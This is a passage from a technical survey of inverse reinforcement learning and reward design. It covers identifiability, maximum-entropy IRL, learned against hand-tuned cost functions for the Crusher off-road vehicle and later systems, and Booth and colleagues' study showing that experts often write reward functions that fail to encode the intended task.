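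Researchers disagree about how to classify these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed them to the shift to unfamiliar situations rather than to causal confusion. It also lists recent cases in robot manipulation, including general-purpose policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed either its own remedy or the expensive step of asking the expert during training, and no case-specific remedy has been shown to work for another case.

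### Many rewards for the same behaviour

IRL has a different problem, since many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, as the spill weights for the mug did. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s if the robot follows the demonstrated policy from there. For rewards that depend only on the state, the policy is optimal if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

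expected V(next state) after the demonstrated action ≥ expected V(next state) after a

If the reward is the same number c in every state, V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, the two sides of the condition are equal, and every policy is optimal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. This assumes that the process continues indefinitely. If a run ends at the goal, a constant reward of −1 per step favours reaching it in fewer steps. Multiplying a reward that satisfies the condition by a positive number, or adding two such rewards, gives another that satisfies it. Adding the potential-based terms of Ng, Harada and Russell to a reward gives more rewards with the same optimal policies.

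Some of these differences are harmless, but others matter when the robot is moved to a new environment. Suppose the table in one house stands directly under the only window. One reward function rewards the robot for bringing a mug to the table, and another rewards it for bringing the mug to the window. Every policy has the same return under both, so no demonstration in that house can distinguish them, however many people give demonstrations. In a house with the table in the middle of the room, a robot that learned the second reward would take the mug to the windowsill.

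| | Reward for reaching the table | Reward for reaching the window |
|---|---|---|
| First house, table under the window | Coffee on the table | Coffee on the table |
| Second house, table in mid-room | Coffee on the table | Coffee on the windowsill |

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the constant reward, but it can't decide between the two rewards in the window case, because they have the same margin.

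Demonstrations in both houses would help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if demonstrators randomise their actions in a particular known way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead study how to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A robot with this set could at least detect that its candidate rewards differ in the second house.

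### Matching features

A robot that only has to do as well as the demonstrator in the same environment may not need the right reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature. If the robot's feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is also within ε of the demonstrator's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

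Their algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, with a limit on the size of the weights.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its feature totals, and return to step 2.

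LEARCH, an algorithm that learns planning costs for outdoor vehicles, uses a related idea of margins. When Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops, a designer can pick one of its policies by hand, or the robot can choose among them at random in proportions that match the demonstrator's averages. Suppose a household takes the long route on fifteen of twenty trips and the short route over the sill on five. With the earlier figures, their averages are 6.25 metres, 12.5 seconds and 3.25 ml spilled. No single route has these averages, but a robot that takes the long route 75% of the time matches all three. Matching them also reproduces the household's mistakes. At w = 2, the robot's average cost is 25.25, the same as the household's, whereas always taking the long route would cost 23.

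Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to nearly 2,900 demonstrations, even though an error of 1 is a tenth of the highest possible return. The formula gives a sufficient number for the worst case, so twenty may well be enough in a particular kitchen, but the theorem doesn't promise it. If the true reward includes something the features can't express, the possible loss grows with the size of what is missing.

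### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one that adds no further preferences. They look for a probability P(ζ) for each path ζ that maximises the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

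Here f(ζ) contains the feature totals of a path, and f̃ is their average over the demonstrations. When actions have predictable results, the solution has the form

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where θ contains the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With L(θ) as the average log-probability of a demonstration, the objective and its gradient are

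L(θ) = average of log P(ζ̃ | θ) over the demonstrations ζ̃

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals predicted under the current weights. In each round, the algorithm computes the expected number of visits to each state under the current weights, uses those visits to calculate the predicted totals, and adjusts the weights based on the difference. To avoid listing every path, it works backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected visits.

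In the mug example, suppose there are only the two routes and the weights on metres and seconds stay at 1. The model's probability of the long route is then 1/(1 + exp(9 − 9w)). Spilling has a weight of −w in the reward, so the algorithm raises w when the model predicts more spilling than occurs in the demonstrations.

| w | Probability of long route | Predicted spill | Demonstrated spill | Change to w |
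|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9.9 ml | 3.25 ml | Up |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 ml | 3.25 ml | Up |
| 1.122 | 75% | 3.25 ml | 3.25 ml | None |
| 2 | 99.99% | 1.0 ml | 3.25 ml | Down |

The five trips over the sill help determine the weight w. If all twenty trips had gone the long way, the predicted spill would always be slightly too high, and w would rise forever unless the algorithm also penalised large weights.

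Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. This result measures how well the model predicts drivers' routes, and is weaker evidence that a robot with the same weights would drive well.

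The original method handles chance events only approximately, by assuming they have little effect on behaviour. A later version, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, accounts for people choosing each action before they know how chance events will turn out.

### Telling goals from mistakes

The maximum-entropy model also makes a strong assumption about how rarely people make mistakes. Under the model, someone whose true weight is 2 would take the short route about once in 8,100 trips. A household that takes it on a quarter of its trips, perhaps because people forget about the sill, would get an estimated weight of only 1.12, even if its true weight is 2.

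A small change to the house can make this difference affect the robot's choice of route. Suppose a new cupboard lengthens the route through the hall to 8 metres and 16 seconds. At w = 2, that route still has the lower cost, at 26 against 32 for the short route. At w = 1.12, the short route has the lower cost, at about 23 against 25, so the robot goes over the sill and spills the coffee.

More demonstrations won't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argued that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour, in every possible situation, cannot separate what they want from how well they plan. They describe behaviour as the output of a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit any behaviour perfectly:

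- a perfect planner, with a reward that pays for doing exactly what the person does
- a planner that ignores its reward and always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with the first reward reversed

On the third explanation, a person who carries coffee carefully to the table wants to spill it and is extraordinarily bad at doing so.

Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't single out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Any combination that fits the behaviour can be used to compute it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three combinations above adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic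 explanation has to describe both what people want and the particular ways they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably takes a much longer program, although this part of their case is less formal than the rest.

In practice, a designer can easily rule out that people are trying to spill their coffee. It is harder to choose between ordinary explanations, such as that they don't mind a spill or that they underestimate how much the sill jolts the arm. But ruling out even the absurd explanations requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

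One response is to state the assumption explicitly. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that mistakes are random and less likely the more reward they lose. Other models include specific errors, such as false beliefs or impatience. Another response is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is already known. A researcher might pay people for every millilitre they deliver, model their mistakes, and use the model to interpret what they do at home. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both places. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner in simulated grid worlds in 2019. A learned planner could do better than a wrong assumption, but replacing an exact planner with one that a neural network could learn lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained.

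### Wrong models of the demonstrator

Any such model will be partly wrong, so it matters how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined three standard assumptions: that people act optimally, that they are more likely to choose better actions (*Boltzmann rationality*), and that they follow the causal version of the maximum-entropy model.

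The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can tolerate quite a lot of error. If the optimal actions are always the demonstrator's most frequent ones, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place, even if the other probabilities are wrong. The forgetful household is a simple example. The weight of 1.12 inferred from its demonstrations still favours the long route in the original house, and the error appears only after the cupboard arrives.

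Under any of the three assumptions, a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment responds can lead to a wrong inferred reward, except in trivial cases. For example, someone with w = 2 who discounts at 0.9 per second prefers the short route, as calculated earlier, so an algorithm that assumes no discounting would infer that their w is at most 1. Skalse and Abate measured the size of such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These results again mostly concern what can happen, and they don't show how large the errors are for typical people and tasks.

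### Whether inferring a reward is worth the trouble

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked when IRL is worth the extra work compared with cloning. They first compared the best available guarantees for cloning and for one IRL algorithm, SCIRL. The bound for cloning grows with ε/(1 − γ)², which is much like T²ε because a discount factor of γ corresponds to a run of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound for SCIRL has a similar term, with a constant that may be larger, and adds a term for errors in estimating the features. On this comparison, inferring a reward only adds error, but the bounds are upper limits on the loss, so a method with a worse bound can still perform better.

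Piot and colleagues compared cloning with IRL on randomly generated problems with 50 to 100 states. Cloning did fairly well when the demonstrator's reward assigned an independent random number to every combination of state and action. When the reward was sparse or depended only on the state, cloning did poorly and IRL had the advantage. They suggest that a very informative reward makes it less important to look far ahead, so copying individual actions is enough. IRL's advantage was even clearer when, after the demonstrations, they changed how the environment responded to actions.

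The comparison gave IRL some advantage because the researchers used an exact model of the environment to turn the inferred reward into a policy, while the cloned policy had no such model. A household robot would have to learn a model or practise with the inferred reward, which could mean spilling drinks along the way. Still, most of the rewards that favoured IRL resemble household tasks, where success usually depends on the result, such as delivering a full mug, rather than on the exact sequence of joint movements.

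## Field trials of hand-tuned against learned cost functions

In Piot and colleagues' comparison, IRL had the advantage of an exact model of the environment. An off-road vehicle with a planner has something similar, since its software predicts where each steering command will take it. Given a cost function, it can drive without first practising by trial and error. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) compared hand-written and learned cost functions on such a vehicle in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. The vehicle, Crusher, was a large robot that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation.

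### How terrain becomes a cost

Crusher's software divides the ground into a grid of cells. For each cell it computes features such as the height of the tallest object, the density of material at wheel height and at hull height, and whether the material looks solid. The cost function turns each cell's features into one positive number, and the planner looks for the path whose cells have the lowest total.

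Crusher can drive over some terrain that it would do better to avoid, so marking each cell as passable or impassable is not enough. Its designers have to decide, for example, how far it should push through dense vegetation to get around a small ditch. Silver and colleagues remark that people drive well off-road but are "not good at articulating their preferences". They call writing cost functions by hand one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics. The work requires someone who knows both the perception and planning software in detail, and that person has to start again whenever a colleague changes a feature.

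Crusher had two cost functions. One turned satellite and aerial data into a cost map of the whole test area before a run. The other ran on board and turned camera and laser scanner data into costs for the ground near the vehicle. The software then merged these costs. Silver and colleagues tried to replace both hand-written functions with learned ones, and they measured different things for each.

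### Learning costs from an expert's path

The algorithm they used, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), starts from paths that an expert has driven or drawn on a map. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe the basic loop:

1. Compute the cost of every cell with the current cost function.
2. Plan the cheapest path between the expert's start and end points.
3. Raise the cost of terrain like that on the planner's path, and lower the cost of terrain like that on the expert's path.
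4. Repeat until the planner's paths stop getting closer to the expert's.

Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses 30 metres of brush, and the expert takes a 45-metre trail around it. All terrain starts at a cost of 1 per metre, and each round multiplies the cost of brush by 1.1 and divides the cost of trail by 1.1.

| Rounds | Brush, per metre | Trail, per metre | Direct path | Expert's path | Planner takes |
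|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 45.0 | Brush |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 33.0 | 40.9 | Brush |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 36.3 | 37.2 | Brush |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 39.9 | 33.8 | Trail |

After three rounds the two paths coincide, so the changes cancel. Stopping here would leave only a small margin, so LEARCH makes training harder by lowering the cost of every cell away from the expert's path. With a reduction of 0.5 per metre, the direct path would still have the lower cost after three rounds (24.9 against 33.8), and learning would continue for two more.

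The real algorithm uses features instead of a list of terrain types. In step 3 it fits a simple function of the features that is positive where costs should rise and negative where they should fall, then multiplies the current costs by the exponential of that function. This keeps every cost above zero, as most planners require, and gives a cost to terrain that no expert has visited. LEARCH compares the demonstrations with only the lowest-cost path, while maximum-entropy IRL compares them with a whole distribution of paths.

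Drivers' imperfect paths cause some trouble for this loop. A driver may pass a boulder on the left when the right was slightly shorter. If both paths cross the same grass, no positive cost for grass can give the longer path a lower total cost, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass, which distorts what it learns from other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the increases and decreases equal total weight, so that they cancel in such a case. Because nobody drives an exactly ideal line, they also let the algorithm replace the expert's path with the lowest-cost path in a narrow corridor around it. In one example, the experts' paths ran slightly too close to some trees, which kept the learned cost of the trees down. Using the corridor roughly tripled that cost.

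Demonstrations can also mislead because drivers can't see everything ahead. If a driver enters a dead end and turns back, the recording looks as if the driver had planned a pointless detour from the start. Silver and colleagues removed moments that fitted badly with the rest of the same drive. Removing about 10% of one drive slightly improved predictions of other drives.

### What each method cost in labour

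The clearest comparison of the time each method took is for the overhead map. For a 2 km² site, an expert spent 40 minutes labelling terrain examples for a classifier and another 20 choosing a cost for each class. Drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes. Silver and colleagues then planned routes with each map and compared them with expert paths that had not been used to make either map. Their *validation loss* is 0 if the planned path lies on the expert's path and approaches 1 as the two move apart.

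| Overhead map | Expert time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs for terrain classes | 60 min | 0.56 |
| Learned costs for the same classes | 52 min | 0.52 |
| Learned costs from the full features | 12 min | 0.43 |

The middle row, whose time includes the 40 minutes of labelling, shows that learning better costs for the same five classes accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest came from dropping the classes, which had discarded useful information. A person needs a simplification like this to tune costs by hand, but LEARCH can use the full set of features.

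The onboard cost function took much longer to write. Over more than three years, engineers committed 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters in version control, and they tried others that they never saved. Silver and colleagues estimate that this took hundreds of hours. Three operators produced the final set of demonstrations by driving Crusher by remote control for a few hours, spread over several months. The demonstrations covered only about 3 kilometres, but each moment of a drive counts as a separate example of what to plan with the information available at that point.

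Demonstrations also remain useful when the software changes. Silver and colleagues stored the raw sensor data, so after changing the features they could recompute them and learn new costs without new demonstrations. The demonstrator needed to know how the vehicle should drive, but not how the software worked.

These figures probably overstate the time saved for a team starting from nothing. The few hours don't include designing LEARCH, adapting it to Crusher's planners, or developing the feature software, which both methods used and which engineers had improved throughout those three years. A team that already had working features and a working learning algorithm would see the full saving the next time it retuned the vehicle.

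### Driving with the learned costs

Silver and colleagues tested the overhead maps by running Crusher twice over the same course, once with each map, at two sites. They scored the runs with the onboard cost function, which was still hand-written at the time. With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly farther, but its total cost was 23% lower at one site and 15% lower at the other. It also drove faster on average, though the evidence for that was weaker. The highest cost at any point fell from 265 to 24 at one site and from 518 to 100 at the other. LEARCH became the default method for making overhead maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres with them in trials that its sponsor monitored.

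The learned onboard cost function had a harder test, against a version that engineers had been refining for years. Silver and colleagues drove more than 150 kilometres in total, testing each of four cost functions over 295 segments between waypoints. They couldn't use cost as the measure this time, because the cost functions themselves were being tested, so they recorded how the vehicle moved and how often it needed an emergency stop for safety.

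| Onboard cost function | Mean commanded speed (m/s) | Motor current (A) | Direction switches per metre | Safety stops per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 3.24 | 7.53 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned for the long-range planner | 3.34 | 7.11 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned for the short-range planner | 3.28 | 7.35 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| The same, with adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 7.02 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

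The rate of safety stops doubled because the costs were learned for the wrong planner. Crusher used a long-range planner to find a route and a short-range planner to choose its next movement. The costs were learned for the long-range planner, which ignored limits on turning. Suppose an expert steers round a bush that blocks one metre of a 10-metre path across grass, where grass costs 1 per metre and the bush costs b. The direct path costs 9 + b. If a planner without turning limits can go round in 11 metres, any b above 2 reproduces the expert's choice, and the algorithm might settle on 3. A real vehicle that needs 14 metres to go round would then drive through the bush, because the direct path costs only 12. For this vehicle to go round, b has to be above 5.

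So a cost learned this way is a number that makes a particular planner behave like the expert, not simply a measure of how much the expert dislikes bushes, and it may be wrong for another planner. With this mismatch, Crusher drove faster, turned less and had to be stopped more often. Skalse and Abate's theoretical results about wrong models of the environment concern a similar mismatch.

Learning costs for the short-range planner removed most of the problem but added noise, because that planner considers only a few movements at a time, and none of them may match what the expert did. In the last version, the software first used costs from an earlier round of learning to replace each piece of the demonstration with the available movement that crossed the best terrain. Crusher then drove faster, reversed less and drew less motor current than with the hand-written costs, with no significant difference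 in safety stops.

That finding on safety rests on very few stops. The rates correspond to about 8 stops with the hand-written costs, 16 with those for the wrong planner, and 9 with the best learned version. A rough 95% interval for the best learned version's stop rate runs from less than half to almost three times the rate with the hand-written costs. Silver and colleagues found the doubling from 8 to 16 statistically significant when they compared the systems segment by segment, but in a simple comparison of the two counts, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

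### How fair the comparison was

Validation loss measures how closely a route matches an expert's, which LEARCH is trained to do but the engineers weren't directly trying to do. A vehicle that found a better route than the expert's would have a worse loss than one that copied the expert. Silver and colleagues reduced one possible bias on a larger, 60 km² map by taking the test paths from a team member who had not worked on the overhead costs, and the learned map's loss was still 23% lower than the hand-tuned map's. The repeated runs over the same course are better evidence, because the learned map was scored with a cost function that engineers had written for another purpose.

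All the features were designed by hand, so LEARCH, like other IRL methods with a fixed list of features, could learn only costs that depend on those features. The study therefore compares ways of weighting and combining features more than it compares written objectives with learned ones.

Silver and colleagues also developed the learned system, so they had more reason to fix its problems than to keep improving the hand-written one. When the learned costs for the long-range planner caused too many stops, they diagnosed the fault and tried two more versions. Such work is normal, and the hand-written function had already had three years of it, but an independent team might not have found the fault so quickly. All the results also come from one vehicle.

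### From terrain to driving style

Crusher's learned costs covered only where to drive, but drivers also have preferences about how to move, such as avoiding sharp turns. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) had already addressed such preferences for a robotic car in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. Their algorithm inferred the trade-offs between the planner's costs from a few demonstrated trajectories. A car park suits this approach because the terrain is uniform and the hard part is choosing a path through it.

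Silver's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (2010), applied the Crusher approach to both terrain and driving style on several robots. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) directly compared learned and hand-tuned preferences for manoeuvres, in simulation and on a real vehicle. The learned version drove better and took less of the experts' time. This extends the earlier result to a different kind of preference, but it is only a partial replication because the Crusher team, which ran the comparison, also developed the method.

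A road car's planner has to handle motorways, junctions and heavy traffic with one reward. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) describe how Baidu tuned the planner in Apollo, its self-driving software. They write that judging one set of parameters by hand can take thousands of driving scenarios, and that a reward that does badly in a new scenario may need further tuning and extra parameters.

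The method generates random trajectories for the car at each recorded moment and trains a small neural network to score the human's trajectory above them. LEARCH, by contrast, plans a best path in every round. The network takes 21 features, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest obstacle, and also learns how much weight to give each point in the next eight seconds. The method compares trajectories only within the same scene, because differences between a motorway and a crowded street could otherwise outweigh those between good and bad driving.

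The training data came from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving, which the team filtered to 718 million frames and compared with 2.8 billion random trajectories. Fan and colleagues then ran more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each:

| | Baidu's method | Alternative learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Within the speed limit | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration within range | 99.33% | 86.80% |
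| Forward jerk within range | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways jerk within range | 82.77% | 82.57% |

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. The alternative was a network that learned to tell human trajectories from random ones across all scenes at once. The large differences in forward motion support comparing trajectories scene by scene, but they don't show that learning beats hand tuning, because the table has no hand-tuned reward. Cars also drove more than 25,000 miles on public roads with the learned reward between April and July 2018. Fan and colleagues call the performance good but give no comparison, so the road trial mainly shows that a company was willing to use a learned reward in traffic.

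### Off-road comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Engineers still commonly tune cost maps by hand for off-road driving. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) describes this tuning as extremely challenging and dependent on expertise. However, more recent comparisons use much stronger perception software than Crusher had, and it helps hand-designed methods as well as learned ones.

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used a procedure much like LEARCH to train a neural network on about half of a four-hour set of expert driving, and kept the rest for testing. They then tried it on a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a snowy 1.4-kilometre course with vegetation and man-made obstacles. They mainly compared it with a formula that engineers had designed by hand for an earlier system, with coefficients tuned by IRL.

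| Cost function | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully learned | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Hand-designed formula, learned weights | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Fully learned, with extra caution | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |
| Fully learned, without map completion | 1 | 4 | 4.33 |

"Collisions" here includes those that the safety operator prevented. The numbers in the first two rows are too small to show which approach is safer, but they give no sign that the fully learned version had an advantage. On recorded drives from the main test site, its planned paths were closer to the expert's than the formula's were. On drives from a second site, not included in the training data, the formula was level with it or very slightly better (1.397 against 1.399 on the measure of distance between paths).

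The fully learned version and the formula both failed at a set of traffic cones because they gave the cones too low a cost. The training drives contained no cones, and the formula's map did not represent them properly. The cautious version predicts a range of costs for each cell and gives more weight to the worst when the vehicle is moving fast. Its predictions for the cones varied widely, so it gave them a higher cost and the vehicle went round them. The added caution slowed the vehicle, but it helped in a situation that no demonstration had covered.

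Map completion means training the network to fill in ground the sensors haven't yet seen. The version without map completion, which also used a smaller network, planned a route into vegetation that was out of view and got stuck. On this course, the quality of the map seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the cost function was hand-tuned or learned.

Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, also used overhead maps, but had far more data than the Crusher team. They used 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks that drivers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project, along with satellite images and laser scans from aircraft. For comparison, they designed a map by hand from slope, ruggedness, step height, vegetation and known roads, and searched exhaustively for the best weights at each site.

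Researchers compared a learned cost map with a hand-designed one by measuring how far each map's routes strayed from 356 routes that people had driven. Because there are often several good ways to go off-road, they used the closest of four routes suggested by each map. The average gap was 61.3 metres for the learned map and 68.4 metres for the hand-designed one, and the learned map was closer on 62.5% of the routes. The learned map used the same settings everywhere, whereas the best hand-tuned weights differed so much between sites that no single set would have worked for all of them.

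Learning alone didn't guarantee this result. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, 2025), which also learns costs from expert driving and criticises hand-tuned functions as prone to bias, had an average gap of 91.6 metres in the same test, clearly worse than the hand-designed map. When Viswanath and colleagues trained their own model on the driven tracks alone, it gave almost the same score to heavily used routes and rarely used alternatives. Tracks show where a vehicle could drive but give no evidence that the untouched hillside beside them is dangerous. The model separated the two kinds of route much better after the team added mapped roads and written rules, such as one that lowers a slope's score as it gets steeper. The best learned map therefore contains a good deal of hand-written knowledge.

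The researchers state that their measure shows agreement with drivers, not whether a route is the best possible, because people also drive out of habit. A trial on a real robot at two new sites partly addressed this limitation by counting how often operators had to step in. Over four routes, they did so twice with the learned map and 14 times with only the robot's short-range planner. The comparison shows the value of an overhead map, but not whether the learned map works better than the hand-designed one, because the robot didn't drive with the latter.

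### A goal that is easy to write

Off-road driving suits demonstrations because nobody can measure directly how good a route is. In drone racing, the goal is to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time, and software can easily compute how far the drone is from the next gate. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a drone called Swift with a written reward and no demonstrations of racing. At each step the main term was

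progress = previous distance to the next gate − current distance to the next gate

A drone that moves away from the gate loses as much reward as it gained by approaching, so it can't earn much by flying back and forth, unlike the robot with the one-sided bonus in the earlier example. Smaller terms rewarded Swift for keeping the next gate in its camera's view and penalised abrupt commands. Crashing brought a larger penalty.

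Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Copying the champions would at best have matched them, whereas the written reward let the policy search for faster lines. Swift had other advantages too, including quicker reactions and direct measurements from a motion sensor.

Even with a written reward, engineers still had to choose weights for the smaller terms and build a simulator in which the drone could crash millions of times without damage. They also had to correct the simulator with recordings of real flights, because the first version didn't match the drone's real movements and sensor errors closely enough.

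Swift was trained to complete the track quickly, although the goal was to beat an opponent, and it had no information about where the other drone was. A human pilot with a comfortable lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it could take unnecessary risks when ahead and too few when behind.

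## How people write rewards and give demonstrations: surveys, audits and user studies

Swift's designers could check their reward against lap times, but engineers more often train a policy, watch what it does, and change the reward until the behaviour looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert RL practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had used trial and error.

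This works well enough for mistakes that show up while the engineer is watching. But a reward can also have mistakes that appear only when the furniture moves or a colleague switches to another learning algorithm. To find out how often people make such mistakes, researchers need a task with a known right answer.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues used a task called *Hungry Thirsty*, modified from one that Singh, Lewis and Barto devised in 2009. The agent is on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on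 which the agent is not hungry.

Writing a reward meant choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward was the task metric itself, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had worked with RL in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers paid each person $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. After the first 12 struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, the other 18 got a 4 × 4 one.

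All but one of the 30 participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although the task didn't require it. Sixteen participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse on the task metric than the best policy under the correct reward. Twenty-five rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners, so 11 people had written a reward that was right in some layouts and wrong in others.

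Two of the submitted rewards show how this happens.

| State of the agent | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | −0.05 |

Both columns seem to rank the states sensibly. But suppose the agent leaves the water, walks to the food, eats for ten steps (about how long it takes to get thirsty) and walks back thirsty. It could instead have spent all those steps drinking at the water.

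| | Trip to the food | Drinking for as long |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric, food 9 steps away | 10 | 0 |
| First participant's reward, food 9 steps away | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Second participant's reward, food 3 steps away | 11.4 | 8 |
| Second participant's reward, food 9 steps away | 14.1 | 14 |

Under the first reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for the whole run, which leaves the agent permanently hungry. The second reward works when the food is close. When the food is nine steps away, a trip that reaches it earns barely more than staying at the water. On about six attempts in ten, the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back without eating, so on average it earns more by staying.

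Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, and traced most of the invalid rewards to a habit of judging how good each state was compared with the others. Most participants (83%) talked about the states this way. The first participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and should get the maximum, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that the other two states belonged somewhere in between. But an RL algorithm adds up the rewards over time, so a mildly pleasant state that the agent can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that takes some trouble to reach. A household would make the same mistake if it rewarded the mug robot for every second it held a full mug level, because the robot could collect that reward all afternoon without leaving the counter.

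Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing it didn't always help. The second participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone found the same short-sighted reading of rewards in 2015, among non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

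The incentives may explain some of the shaping. The $10 bonus depended on how well an agent did throughout training, which gave people a reason to choose rewards that an agent could learn from quickly. A reward whose best policy is to starve is still a mistake. The sample of 30 is also small, and is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Still, these people had only four numbers to choose, whereas a real robot's reward often has more terms, and nobody can compute the right answer afterwards.

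### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly and still be hard to learn from. Booth and colleagues suspected that engineers who design rewards by trial and error tune them to whichever algorithm they are using, much as Crusher's learned costs suited one planner and caused trouble with another.

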